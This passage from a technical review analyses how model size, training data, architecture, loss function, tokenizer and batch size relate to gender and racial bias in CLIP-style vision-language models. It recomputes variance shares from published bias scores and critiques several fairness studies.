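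On CelebA, the choice among three datasets of equal size mattered more than patch width or, in the separate size comparisons, using a larger encoder. Each entry comes from one or a few training runs, and the QuickGELU problem may affect the results for all three datasets. But LAION-400M keeps its lead with both encoders, and a loading fault that lowers ImageNet accuracy by a similar amount for all three datasets is unlikely to have caused an 11-point gap between them.

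## Crossing model size with data source and data size

A matched pair of models differs in one factor and shares the others, so it tests that factor only at the shared values. For example, a pair trained on LAION can show whether a larger encoder raises bias with that data, but not whether it would also do so with OpenAI's data. Testing both requires a factorial design, which has a model for every combination of the factors. Two encoder sizes and two data sources make four combinations, or cells.

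In *Size ≠ Fairness*, a version of *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) planned an eight-cell grid crossing two encoders (ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14), two data sources (OpenAI's private set and LAION) and two data sizes (400 million and 2 billion pairs). No public OpenAI model was trained on 2 billion pairs, so their results cover six models. These six complete a grid of encoder size against data source at 400 million pairs, and another of encoder size against data size on LAION.

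### Splitting the variation among four models

The table shows the Max Skew between men and women for crime labels on FairFace. All four models trained on about 400 million pairs.

| | OpenAI's private set | LAION-400M | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 1.19 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.23 | 2.18 | 1.205 |
| Average | 0.71 | 1.315 | 1.0125 |

The main effect of a factor is the average change in the score when that factor changes. Moving from ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14 lowers the score by 0.96 on OpenAI's data and raises it by 1.73 on LAION. The main effect of size is the average of the two changes:

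$$\text{size}=\frac{-0.96+1.73}{2}=0.385$$

Replacing OpenAI's data with LAION lowers the score by 0.74 for the small encoder and raises it by 1.95 for the large one:

$$\text{source}=\frac{-0.74+1.95}{2}=0.605$$

The interaction is half the difference between the two effects of size. It would be zero if a larger encoder changed the score by the same amount on both datasets:

$$\text{interaction}=\frac{1.73-(-0.96)}{2}=1.345$$

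With four cells, the squares of these three numbers add up exactly to the total variation, meaning the sum of the squared distances of the four scores from their average:

$$0.385^2+0.605^2+1.345^2=0.148+0.366+1.809=2.323$$

Dividing each square by 2.323 gives 6 per cent for size, 16 per cent for source and 78 per cent for the interaction. These shares are a calculation from the published scores. Al Sahili and colleagues don't report such a split. The same arithmetic for their other crime-label results gives:

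| Test | OpenAI B/32 | OpenAI L/14 | LAION B/32 | LAION L/14 | Size | Source | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, gender | 1.19 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 2.18 | 6% | 16% | 78% |
| FairFace, race | 1.81 | 5.28 | 1.64 | 2.76 | 62% | 21% | 16% |
| PATA, gender | 1.09 | 0.20 | 1.86 | 3.10 | 1% | 74% | 25% |
| PATA, race | 3.59 | 1.54 | 0.69 | 2.18 | 2% | 28% | 70% |

Across the same four models, the factor with the largest share varies with the attribute and the dataset. It is model size for race on FairFace, data source for gender on PATA, and the interaction between size and source in the other two rows.

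A factor with a small main effect can still matter. On PATA, model size accounts for 2 per cent of the variation in race scores, but moving to the larger encoder lowers the score by 2.05 on OpenAI's data and raises it by 1.49 on LAION. These changes mostly cancel when averaged. A developer choosing an encoder works with one dataset, so they would see one of these changes rather than the average.

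### One model in each cell

Each cell holds a single model, so the calculation can't separate an interaction from noise. A chance error in one of the four scores spreads equally over size, source and interaction. Suppose neither factor had any effect and the four scores differed only through random variation of equal size. Each part would then receive a third of the variation on average, but there would be about a 35 per cent chance that one part received 78 per cent or more.

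The choice of test photographs adds too little noise to explain the interaction for gender on FairFace. Max Skew is unstable when labels are rare, and the LAION ViT-L/14 gives crime labels to only 3 per cent of faces, so its score of 2.18 could easily have been 1.5 or 3.1 with other photographs. But across all four models, the choice of photographs gives the interaction a standard error of roughly 0.23, against an estimate of 1.345. Noise between training runs is a bigger concern, because nobody has measured it for these scores. Training two or three models per cell with different seeds would show how much scores vary when neither factor changes.

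The split also depends on how bias is measured. If each test has equal numbers of men and women, the gap between them in percentage points can be calculated from the published scores and harm rates. On FairFace, the gap is about 6.0 for OpenAI's ViT-B/32, 2.7 for its ViT-L/14, 2.2 for the LAION ViT-B/32 and 3.1 for the LAION ViT-L/14. The interaction between model size and data source still accounts for the largest share of the variation, at 52 per cent, but the LAION models are now less biased on average than OpenAI's (2.7 against 4.3), whereas by Max Skew they are more biased (1.3 against 0.7).

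Of the four tests, the gender test on PATA gives the best support for the view that the data source matters most. The gaps are about 2.1 and 0.9 points for the OpenAI models and 7.7 and 9.7 for the LAION models, and the data source accounts for 95 per cent of the variation. However, the test compares only two OpenAI models with two LAION models.

### What the paper concludes

Al Sahili and colleagues conclude that a larger encoder reduces gender skew in OpenAI's models but increases both gender and racial skew in the LAION models. The crime-label scores for the models trained on 400 million pairs fit this pattern on both test sets. Because both groups of models use the same loss function, the researchers infer that the training data determines how extra parameters affect skew. This inference is reasonable, although the two groups could also differ in other parts of their training.

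The paper contradicts itself about which data source causes more gender bias. According to the abstract, OpenAI's data leads to more gender bias and LAION to more racial bias. The conclusion likewise describes a switch to LAION as trading "improved gender fairness for heightened racial skew". But the introduction calls LAION models "markedly more gender-biased", and they are also more gender-biased at both encoder sizes in the results on data source.

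The scores match the introduction more closely than the abstract. For crime labels, LAION models have higher gender skew in three of the four matched comparisons and lower racial skew in three of four. With the large encoder, gender skew on FairFace is 2.18 for the LAION model and 0.23 for its matched model. On PATA, the figures are 3.10 and 0.20. The scores match the abstract's claim only for the small encoder's gender skew on FairFace and the large encoder's racial skew on PATA.

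Some of the confusion may come from copying errors in the tables of differences. In the gender table, the rows for encoder size in LAION-400M models repeat those for OpenAI's models. As a result, a larger encoder appears to lower gender skew by 0.96 on LAION-400M, but the actual change is a rise of 1.73. The correct LAION-400M figures appear under the label for LAION-2B, and the real LAION-2B differences are missing. In the race table, the comparison of data sources for ViT-L/14 repeats the one for ViT-B/32, so the table omits a fall of 2.52 on FairFace and a rise of 0.64 on PATA.

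The paper's text has similar problems. It says the LAION-2B ViT-L/14 model has the highest rate of crime labels, but the table of scores shows that the model gave these labels to 3 per cent of FairFace photographs, the joint lowest rate. The calculations here use only that table.

### What changes along with "size"

The two encoders differ in parameter count and patch width, and they may also differ in image resolution. Al Sahili and colleagues describe resizing photographs to 336 pixels for ViT-L/14 and 224 for ViT-B/32, so the large encoder would divide each photograph into 576 patches and the small one into 49. A larger effect on one dataset could come from the finer view of the face, the extra parameters or both.

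The higher resolution, 336 pixels, matches one of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 models, but OpenCLIP's settings for the LAION ViT-L/14 use 224. If the researchers ran the LAION model at 336, its inputs were larger than those it was trained on, and this mismatch could explain part of the interaction. If they ran it at 224, the two large models used different resolutions.

The paper also overstates the difference in parameters. It gives 63 million for ViT-B/32 and 428 million for ViT-L/14, a ratio of nearly seven. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) gives the full count for ViT-B/32 as 151 million, which makes the ratio less than three.

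### Encoder size against data size on LAION

The other complete grid holds the data source fixed and crosses encoder size with data size. Encoder size has the largest share in three of the four tests. These shares are also calculated from the published scores.

| Test | B/32, 400M | B/32, 2B | L/14, 400M | L/14, 2B | Encoder size | Data size | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, gender | 0.45 | 1.07 | 2.18 | 2.65 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
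| FairFace, race | 1.64 | 1.30 | 2.76 | 4.02 | 81% | 5% | 14% |
| PATA, gender | 1.86 | 1.98 | 3.10 | 1.24 | 3% | 42% | 54% |
| PATA, race | 0.69 | 1.34 | 2.18 | 4.64 | 64% | 27% | 9% |

The larger encoder has the higher skew in seven of eight comparisons. Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues (2024) had already found in *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* that, on videos of people, larger transformer encoders made harmful predictions with higher confidence. However, a model can become more confident in its harmful predictions without making them more often.

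When LAION grows from 400 million to 2 billion pairs, some of Al Sahili and colleagues' bias scores get worse and others improve, although they describe every measure as getting worse. Skew for crime labels rises in six of eight comparisons. When the tests on warmth and assertiveness are included, skew rises in 14 of 24 comparisons and falls in 10. The share of faces that receive a crime label falls by a point in three of four comparisons and doesn't rise in the fourth.

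The models compared on data size in this grid also differ in other ways. The LAION-2B models generally saw more than twice as many samples in training as the LAION-400M models. Their data was also filtered less strictly. Birhane and colleagues point out that LAION-400M kept only image-caption pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.30, while the later collection accepted pairs from 0.28, so the larger set includes looser matches.

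### When more data has opposite effects

The best-known earlier study of data size, by Birhane and colleagues, used 597 photographs from the Chicago Face Database. Everyone in them wears the same grey T-shirt and has a neutral expression, so the background and clothing can't influence the result. Each model chose one of eight captions for every face: "human being", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" or "suspicious person". The table shows the percentage of faces that models trained on LAION-400M and on LAION-2B captioned "criminal".

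| | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 99 → 80 | 89 → 49 | 12 → 77 |
| Latino men | 98 → 51 | 84 → 38 | 2 → 71 |
| White men | 89 → 33 | 63 → 27 | 8 → 61 |
| Asian men | 89 → 10 | 42 → 10 | 0 → 29 |
| Black women | 81 → 8 | 44 → 33 | 21 → 41 |
| Latina women | 16 → 1 | 21 → 14 | 4 → 39 |
| White women | 9 → 1 | 13 → 21 | 2 → 23 |
| Asian women | 11 → 0 | 7 → 2 | 0 → 7 |
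| Average of the groups | 62 → 23 | 45 → 24 | 6 → 44 |

With more training data, the base encoders gave the label less often and the large encoder gave it much more often. For Black and Latino men, the abstract reports increases of 65 and 69 "per cent" with the large encoder and decreases of 20 and 47 per cent with the small ones. These figures are percentage points, and the decreases are for ViT-B/32 only. The large encoder's rate for Latino men rose 37-fold.

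Averaged across ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, more data lowers the rate at which the models call people criminals by only 0.6 points, because a fall of 39 points in one encoder and a rise of 38 in the other nearly cancel. When the variation in the group averages is split as before, encoder size accounts for 17 per cent, data size for almost none, and the interaction between them for 83 per cent. A researcher who left out the interaction term would conclude that data size has no effect on this rate.

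Patch width probably isn't the main reason. ViT-B/16 has about the same number of parameters as ViT-B/32 (150 and 151 million), but its patches are nearly as small as those of ViT-L/14. Replacing ViT-B/32 with ViT-B/16 in the calculation leaves the interaction at 84 per cent.

The increase for the large encoder is less serious than it looks, however, because for men "criminal" mostly replaced another negative label, "suspicious person". For Black men, the share labelled "criminal" rose by about 63 points in the breakdown by caption, while "suspicious person" fell by 65 and "human being" rose by 1. For white men, "criminal" rose by 54, "suspicious person" fell by 52 and "human being" fell by 2. Women fared worse, with "human being" falling by 56 points for white women and 41 for Latina women. Averaged over the eight groups, the share labelled "human being" fell by 6 points with the large encoder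 but rose by 27 with ViT-B/32 and 39 with ViT-B/16. By this measure, more data still helped the base encoders and not the large one, but the harm to the large one is much smaller. The animal labels, which the abstract describes as declining, were close to zero with both datasets.

A model can also use the label less often but more unequally. With ViT-B/32, more data lowered the rate for both Black and white men but widened the gap between them from 10 to 46 points. With ViT-L/14, the gap grew from 4 to 16 points. The relative gap, measured as in Max Skew, rose from 0.11 to 1.39 with ViT-B/32 and fell from 0.53 to 0.26 with ViT-L/14. Judged only by the relative gap between these two groups, more data makes the small encoder worse and the large one better, which is the reverse of the headline finding.

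The study's 14 models come from at most about eight training runs, so they are not 14 independent tests. Some of the LAION-400M entries are weights from successive passes of the same run. The published percentages also pool entries. For example, the rate for Asian men with ViT-B/32 is 88.94 per cent, which is impossible for 52 photographs but equals 185 out of 208, or four results per photograph. Two of the four entries use the QuickGELU activation function and two use the standard one, so half of them probably ran with a function that doesn't match their weights. The ViT-B/16 figures for LAION-400M also seem to include the wider 240-pixel variant.

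Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that different labels, caption wording or models could reverse the results, and that batch size, tokenizer and training length probably influenced them, but they still attribute the damage directly to dataset scaling. The results of Al Sahili and colleagues show how much the captions matter. They tested ViT-L/14 models trained on the same two datasets, probably the same checkpoints that Birhane and colleagues used. With captions that pair the name of a group with "criminal" or "animal", the models labelled 3 per cent of FairFace photographs as criminals at both data sizes. A jump from 6 to 44 per cent under one list of captions and no change under another is poor evidence for a general effect of data size, although it is good evidence that the two checkpoints differ.

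### Impressions of faces

*Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models judge strangers' faces as people do. It used 1,004 computer-generated faces, each rated by at least 30 people on 34 attributes, some visible, such as hair colour, and some not, such as trustworthiness. For trustworthiness, the study took each face's cosine similarity to "a photo of someone who is trustworthy" and subtracted its similarity to "a photo of someone who is devious". A model's score is the rank correlation between these differences and the human ratings. A high correlation means that the model shares human prejudices about who looks trustworthy.

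Of the 43 models tested, 27 form a full factorial design that crosses three encoders (ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14), three data sizes (80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION pairs) and three training lengths (3, 13 and 34 billion samples). Cherti and colleagues trained these 27 for their study of scaling. Since every data size occurs equally often with every training length, longer training can't explain the effect of data size, whereas it could in the comparisons of LAION-400M with LAION-2B above.

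| Attribute | 80 million | 400 million | 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Cute | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Gay | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Smug | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Trustworthy | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Alert | −0.14 | −0.17 | −0.29 |
| Average of all 34 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Even models trained on 80 million pairs match human ratings of visible attributes such as happiness, but only those trained on 2 billion do so for trustworthiness. Wolfe and colleagues infer that models need a great deal of data to pick up subtle prejudices. The trustworthiness result is the strongest of its kind in the study, but it comes from a search through 34 attributes. Between 400 million and 2 billion pairs, agreement with human ratings changes significantly for nine attributes, rising for seven and falling for two. Chance alone would produce about two significant changes among the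 34.

Wolfe and colleagues then fitted a regression to all 918 correlations (27 models times 34 attributes). Data size was a significant predictor, with a coefficient of 0.088 and a $t$-value of 4.5, while training length and parameter count were not. They divided data size by its maximum, so 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion pairs became 0.03, 0.18 and 1. The fitted line therefore rises by 0.01 from 80 million to 400 million and by 0.07 from there to 2 billion, whereas the actual averages rise by 0.09 and 0.02. Both increase with data size, but the regression places most of the increase after 400 million pairs, when most of it actually happens before.

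The finding that parameters play "no detectable role" is weaker than it sounds. The regression includes the parameters of the image encoder and of the text encoder as separate variables, but ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 are almost the same size, and the image and text encoders are both larger in ViT-L/14, so the effects of the two variables are hard to separate. Their coefficients have standard errors of about 3.7 and 5.5, while the outcome can only lie between −1 and 1, so the regression would miss even a strong effect of encoder size. A single variable for the three encoders would have tested this effect properly.

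Wolfe and colleagues could also have used the grid to test for interactions, such as whether more data has a greater effect on ViT-L/14 than on ViT-B/32, but they included no interaction terms. Birhane and colleagues found a reversal between base and large encoders, so testing for interactions is the most useful analysis that someone could still run on these 27 models, and it would need no new training.

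The best predictor in the regression was how much the human raters agreed about an attribute. The more they agreed, the more closely the models matched their ratings, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.76 across three families of models. Wolfe and colleagues conclude that models learn the prejudices that a society shares. Part of this correlation is a statistical artifact, though, because the average rating is noisier when raters disagree, which limits how closely any model can match it.

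### From 1 billion to 100 billion pairs

*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of data size better than earlier work and covers a much wider range. It compares nine SigLIP models, one for each combination of three encoders (ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14) and three dataset sizes (1, 10 and 100 billion image-text pairs). The smaller datasets are random samples of the largest, so source and filtering stay the same. Every model was trained on 100 billion examples, counting repeats, which meant 100 passes over the smallest dataset and one over the largest. Batch size and tokenizer were also the same.

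To measure gender bias, they showed each model random pictures from ImageNet, most of which have nothing to do with gender, and counted how often it chose the label "Male" over "Female". A model without a gender bias would choose "Male" about 50 per cent of the time.

| Encoder | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 83.2 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| ViT-L/16 | 88.2 | 86.4 | 85.5 |
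| ViT-H/14 | 86.8 | 85.0 | 86.6 |

Using a hundred times as much data did not change the score. Splitting the variation as before attributes 55 per cent to encoder size, 5 per cent to data size and 40 per cent to their interaction (again calculated from the published scores). But the nine scores span only five points. If the interaction is only noise between runs, that noise has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, and neither encoder size ($p\approx0.18$) nor data size has a significant effect.

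Wang and colleagues also used FairFace to test links between gender and occupation, for example whether a model prefers "secretary" or "manager" for photographs of women and of men. Increasing the data from 10 to 100 billion pairs did not weaken these links for the largest encoder. Wang and colleagues do report that, for pictures of everyday objects, more data narrows the gaps in accuracy between rich and poor households and between world regions. The evidence for regions is fairly consistent, since the gap is smallest at 100 billion pairs for all three encoders. The income gap, however, fell from 32.5 to 29.0 points with ViT-B/16, rose from 29.7 to 30.4 with ViT-L/16 and barely changed with ViT-H/14.

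These results can fit with those of Wolfe and colleagues if data size matters up to a few hundred million pairs and little after that, although the two teams measured different things. That pattern would also help explain why Ghate and colleagues found only a small average effect of data size across 131 checkpoints, most of them trained on large sets. It doesn't explain the reversal in the crime labels between LAION-400M and LAION-2B, but the filter and the training length also changed between those two.

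The split for the nine SigLIP models covers only the differences among them. All nine learned from the same web data and prefer "Male" about 86 per cent of the time. Varying the amount of that data can't show whether its content causes the preference. Testing that requires changing which image-text pairs the models train on.

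## Architecture, tokenizer, batch size and training length

Besides model size, the type of image encoder, the loss function, the tokenizer, the batch size and the length of training could each change what a model learns from the same image-caption pairs. Researchers have tested encoder types and loss functions directly, though mostly in models without a text encoder. The argument that the tokenizer, batch size and training length affect bias rests more on plausible mechanisms than on bias scores.

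### Convolutional and transformer encoders

The early layers of a convolutional network process only a small neighbourhood of each pixel, and only later layers combine information from distant parts of the picture. A Vision Transformer can relate any patch to any other from its first layer. Mandal, Leavy and Little (2023) argue in *Biased Attention* that this global attention lets a transformer collect more cues to a person's gender and so learn gender stereotypes more thoroughly.

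They tested the idea on eight image classifiers, four of each type, that had already learned to recognize objects. They built two training sets of 3,600 photographs from Google searches, showing CEOs, engineers, nurses and school teachers. One set had equal numbers of men and women in every occupation. In the other, men made up 90 per cent of the CEOs and engineers, and women made up 90 per cent of the nurses and teachers. The team fine-tuned each classifier five times on each set, which made 80 models, and tested them on 1,200 photographs with equal numbers of men and women. Their measure, accuracy difference, is the gap between a classifier's accuracy after balanced training and after skewed training. A classifier that ignores gender should be about equally accurate after either.

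| Network | Type | Accuracy difference | As a share of balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | convolutional | 0.06 | 10% |
| Inception v3 | convolutional | 0.10 | 15% |
| VGG16 | convolutional | 0.10 | 18% |
| ResNet-152 | convolutional | 0.18 | 24% |
| ViT-L/16 | transformer | 0.13 | 31% |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 0.17 | 39% |
| ViT-B/32 | transformer | 0.18 | 39% |
| ViT-L/32 | transformer | 0.20 | 42% |

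The convolutional networks average 0.11 and the transformers 0.17, and Mandal and colleagues conclude that transformers amplify gender bias more. With only eight networks, the difference could be due to chance. A gap at least this large appears in 8 of the 70 ways to divide the networks into two groups of four ($p=0.11$).

A bigger problem is that the transformers did poorly even after balanced training, which makes them a weak basis for comparing architectures. Dividing the accuracy difference by the figure in the last column gives the accuracy after balanced training, which is about 64 per cent for the convolutional networks but only 45 per cent for the transformers. After skewed training, the transformers' accuracy fell to about 28 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four occupations. A classifier that used only gender would also get 25 per cent, so the result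 fits the researchers' explanation. The training procedure differed as well. The team retrained only the last two blocks of each convolutional network but every layer of each transformer, and retraining more layers can let a network learn more of the skew, whatever its architecture.

A second experiment counts against the proposed mechanism. The team measured how much closer photographs of each occupation were to photographs of men than to photographs of women, and added up the absolute values of the scores for the four occupations.

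| | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Faces visible, skewed training | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Faces visible, balanced training | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Faces masked, skewed training | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Faces masked, balanced training | 0.79 | 0.44 |

Hiding the faces narrowed the gap in bias between transformers and the other models after skewed training, and reversed it after balanced training. If transformers were more biased because they pick up clothes and surroundings, the gap should have widened, since clothes and surroundings are all that remains. Mandal and colleagues say they are not sure why it didn't.

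Their test of CLIP is more relevant here, because OpenAI trained its convolutional and transformer models on the same data. They had two encoders of each type label photographs from a list of 100 occupations, and recorded the share of photographs that received one of the three most common labels. For women, the shares were 49 and 56 per cent with the convolutional encoders and 54 and 63 per cent with the transformers. For men, they were 47 and 46 per cent with the convolutional encoders and 50 and 45 per cent with the transformers. The ranges overlap, and the number of photographs is unclear. The measure also shows how concentrated the labels are, not how stereotyped they are. ViT-B/32's three most common labels for men, for example, include "hairdresser". Running a standard gender test on all nine models OpenAI released would be an easy improvement.

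Studies of larger collections of checkpoints don't establish whether architecture affects bias. Ghate and colleagues found no significant effect of architecture, but few of their models were convolutional. Sarridis and colleagues rank model families by average worst-group accuracy on CelebA. The two convolutional families, ConvNeXt and ResNet, score 83.7 and 55.1 per cent, and CLIP's Vision Transformers score 71.0. ConvNeXt and ResNet were trained on different datasets, which could easily explain the gap between them.

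### Architecture search in face recognition

In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, a study of face recognition, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) make the strongest claim that architecture causes bias. They write that biases are "inherent to neural network architectures themselves". They trained 29 architectures on gender-balanced subsets of two celebrity photo collections, CelebA and VGGFace2. They also varied the loss function, optimizer and learning rate, for a total of 355 training runs.

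The task was to find another photograph of the same person in a large collection. A photograph's rank is the number of pictures of other people that the network places closer to it than the right match, so a correct answer has rank 0. Rank disparity is the absolute difference between the average ranks for men and women:

$$\left|\operatorname{mean}_{x\in\text{men}}\text{Rank}(x)-\operatorname{mean}_{x\in\text{women}}\text{Rank}(x)\right|$$

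Among the reasonably accurate networks, error and rank disparity were only weakly correlated (0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2), so choosing the most accurate network doesn't ensure a small gap between men and women.

The team then used a search program to design new networks. It started from the Dual Path Network (DPN), an architecture that repeats a block of three operations. The search allowed nine versions of each operation, or 729 combinations. It also chose the loss function, optimizer and learning rate, and optimized for low error and low disparity together. The team retrained the best candidates and their strongest competitors with three random seeds.

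| Training data | Network | Error (%) | Rank disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ArcFace, an existing system | 11.30 | 4.60 |
| CelebA | best network from the search | 3.22 | 1.96 |
| VGGFace2 | DPN | 3.56 | 0.27 |
| VGGFace2 | best network from the search | 3.66 | 0.23 |

The improvement is large on CelebA and slight on VGGFace2. The new networks also did better on race and age, which the search had not used. The network trained on VGGFace2 stored less information about gender. A small classifier using its final layer could tell men from women 70 per cent of the time, compared with 86 to 91 per cent for three versions of DPN. This is good evidence that design and training settings change what a network encodes about people when the photographs stay the same. The search changed both, so the result does not isolate the effect of architecture.

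How much fairer the new networks are depends on the measure. Rank disparity tends to shrink when a network makes fewer mistakes overall. The network from the search on VGGFace2 had a rank disparity of 0.23, against 0.60 for a much less accurate network from a rival search method. But the VGGFace2 network had a larger relative gap in error rates, 0.58 against 0.49. Absolute and relative gaps lead to different conclusions here, as percentage points and Max Skew do for crime labels.

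The lowest disparity in the paper, 0.03, looks like luck. It came from applying an existing debiasing method, which randomly flips training labels for the group with better accuracy, to one of the three networks from the CelebA search. The same method raised the disparity of the other two from 2.27 to 5.46 and from 1.96 to 4.50. When a method shifts the advantage from one group to the other, the gap passes through zero, and one network may have stopped near that point.

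Equal numbers of men and women do not make the training data neutral. In *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification*, Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues (2022) varied the proportion of men in a training set of fixed size and found that accuracy for men and women was equal only when about 10 per cent of the people in the set were men. Some of the disparity that Dooley and colleagues found with balanced data may therefore come from the photographs.

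They cite the same paper for the idea that bias is "baked in" before training. Cherepanova and colleagues tested two types of network with random weights, which had learned nothing, and both still identified men more accurately than women. This gap can't come from training data, but it could come from the test photographs instead of the architecture. If pictures of the same man look more alike than pictures of the same woman, because of hairstyles or make-up for instance, even a crude comparison will match men more easily. Cherepanova and colleagues conclude only that sources of bias exist beyond those they studied. Matching the photographs by their raw pixels, without a network, would show whether the architecture contributes anything.

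The closest later test of these ideas is *Exploring Disparity-Accuracy Trade-offs in Face Recognition Systems* (Jaiswal, Basu and colleagues, 2025), although it covers a different task, predicting gender from a face. The researchers combined ten networks, four loss functions and seven test sets into 266 configurations. Which group had lower accuracy often depended on the test set. CelebSET, which shows Hollywood celebrities, and FARFace, which shows cricketers, both have equal numbers of men and women, but accuracy was lower for men on CelebSET and lower for women on FARFace. A finding that an architecture is biased against women on one test set may therefore not hold on another.

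One of their comparisons does support the view that the model causes bias. A Vision Transformer produces a vector for each patch of an image and another that summarizes the whole image. Accuracy was lower for men when the final classifier used only the summary vector, but lower for women on most test sets when it used the average of the patch vectors. Both versions started from the same pre-trained weights and were trained on the same photographs.

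Jaiswal and colleagues also conclude that larger models have smaller gaps, but their models differed in training data as well as size. The smallest, with 8 million parameters, was trained only on about 17,000 photographs. The largest, with 7 billion, had already been extensively pre-trained.

### The training objective

Changing the loss function alone can change a model's bias. *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (Brinkmann, Swoboda and Bartelt, 2023) compared models trained only on images. Some had learned to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same picture (a discriminative objective), and others to fill in missing parts of a picture (a generative one). The study calculated the association score $d$ on 15 tests. The table shows three of these for four base-size transformers, all trained on the same 21,000-category version of ImageNet, according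 to the paper. A positive score means the model links careers more with men than with women, or places European Americans or flowers closer to pleasant images.

| Model | Objective | Men and women, career | European and Native Americans | Flowers and insects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | discriminative | 0.38 | 0.84 | −0.12 |
| MSN | discriminative | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| BEiT | generative | 0.65 | 0.28 | −1.02 |
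| MAE | generative | 0.59 | −1.15 | −1.15 |

Brinkmann and colleagues report that models trained on the same data can have opposite biases. DINO and MAE are an example, with scores of 0.84 and −1.15 in the test on Native Americans. The paper's own example compares MAE with a model named MoCo. That comparison doesn't support the claim, because MoCo was trained on a smaller dataset and both scores in the paper's table are negative.

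The last column is a reason for caution. People find flowers more pleasant than insects, but MAE and BEiT show a strong association in the opposite direction, so the test may not measure pleasantness in these models. Brinkmann and colleagues traced many of the biases in early layers to simple image features such as brightness. An apparent reversal in racial bias could therefore come from two models responding to brightness in opposite ways. The career test, by contrast, has the same sign in all four models, and the training objective seems to change only the strength of the association.

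The same change to the data also had different effects under different training objectives. The researchers trained MoCo and MAE from scratch with and without 159,393 extra pictures in which an image generator swapped the person's gender. The gender score fell from 1.25 to 1.04 for MoCo and rose from 0.50 to 0.55 for MAE, although MAE's change is so small that it could be random variation between training runs.

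### How the tokenizer splits names

OpenAI's tokenizer and many others build their vocabulary by merging. The program starts with single letters, finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large body of text, joins it into a new piece and repeats. Frequent words soon become single pieces, while rare words stay in fragments. Suppose the text contains "maria" 100 times and "amira", which has the same letters, twice. If the program settles ties by taking the leftmost pair, the first four merges are:

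| Merges | "maria" | "amira" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | m·a·r·i·a | a·m·i·r·a |
| 1 | ma·r·i·a | a·m·i·r·a |
| 2 | mar·i·a | a·m·i·r·a |
| 3 | mari·a | a·m·i·r·a |
| 4 | maria | a·m·i·r·a |

With tens of thousands of merges, a tokenizer typically splits a rare name into two or three pieces rather than five. A name that is a single piece has its own vector, which the model learns only from captions with that name. The pieces of a split name also occur in other words, so the text encoder builds the name from vectors that partly reflect those words and could pick up associations unrelated to the people who bear it. Splitting also uses up space. Wang and colleagues cut every caption off after 64 pieces, so a language whose words the tokenizer splits into more pieces loses more of its long captions.

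The tokenizer's effect is hard to isolate because a rare name appears in few captions and is also split into many tokens. If a model treats Maria and Amira differently, either could be the reason. Investigators can count captions in an open dataset such as LAION and compare names that are equally frequent but split differently. A stronger test would be to train two models on the same captions, with a set of rare names added to one model's vocabulary as single tokens.

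Multilingual versions of CLIP offer a partial test. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, audited three of them in ten languages. Two of them, M-CLIP and NLLB-CLIP, keep OpenAI's image encoder and replace the text side, so any difference in bias from the original model must come from the text side. But the tokenizer, the text encoder and the training captions all changed at once, so the comparison can't separate their effects. M-CLIP learned from 3.4 million caption pairs, and NLLB-CLIP from 106,000 image-caption pairs machine-translated into 201 languages. The NLLB-CLIP coefficient in the regression by Ghate and colleagues combines the effects of the same three changes.

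The preprint's numbers don't support the audit's main finding, that every multilingual model has a stronger gender skew than its English-only baseline. The text gives NLLB-CLIP a gender skew of 2.58 for crime labels in English on FairFace, eleven times that of OpenAI's ViT-L/14. Both tables of scores give 0.07, which is lower than the score of any English-only model. Both tables also include 2.58, but one lists it under gender and power and the other under race and crime. For M-CLIP, the text gives the image encoder as ViT-B/32, while a table lists ViT-L/14. M-CLIP's gender skew of 0.87 is lower than its baseline's 1.19 if the text is right, but higher than its baseline's 0.23 if the table is right.

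The abstract of the version published in December 2025 repeats the main finding and adds a fourth model, SigLIP 2. According to Al Sahili and colleagues, this model has less skew for traits of warmth and power, but it inherits the crime associations found in English and amplifies them in languages with few captions, such as Xhosa. They suggest that a text encoder shared across languages carries English gender stereotypes into languages without grammatical gender. This transfer would happen through the encoder's shared weights, so a different tokenizer would not necessarily prevent it.

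### Batch size

Batch size sets how many wrong captions, or negatives, each image is compared with in the contrastive loss. Most negatives are easy to distinguish from the correct caption. For example, if a photograph of a nurse has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.10 with captions about unrelated things, then at a temperature of $\tau=0.01$, 32,767 unrelated captions together add about 0.00007 to the image's loss, while a single caption about a doctor, with a similarity of 0.28, adds about 0.13.

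A larger batch is more likely to contain such a hard negative. If one caption in 100,000 is that close, a batch of 32,768 pairs has a 28 per cent chance of including at least one, and a batch of 160,000 has an 80 per cent chance.

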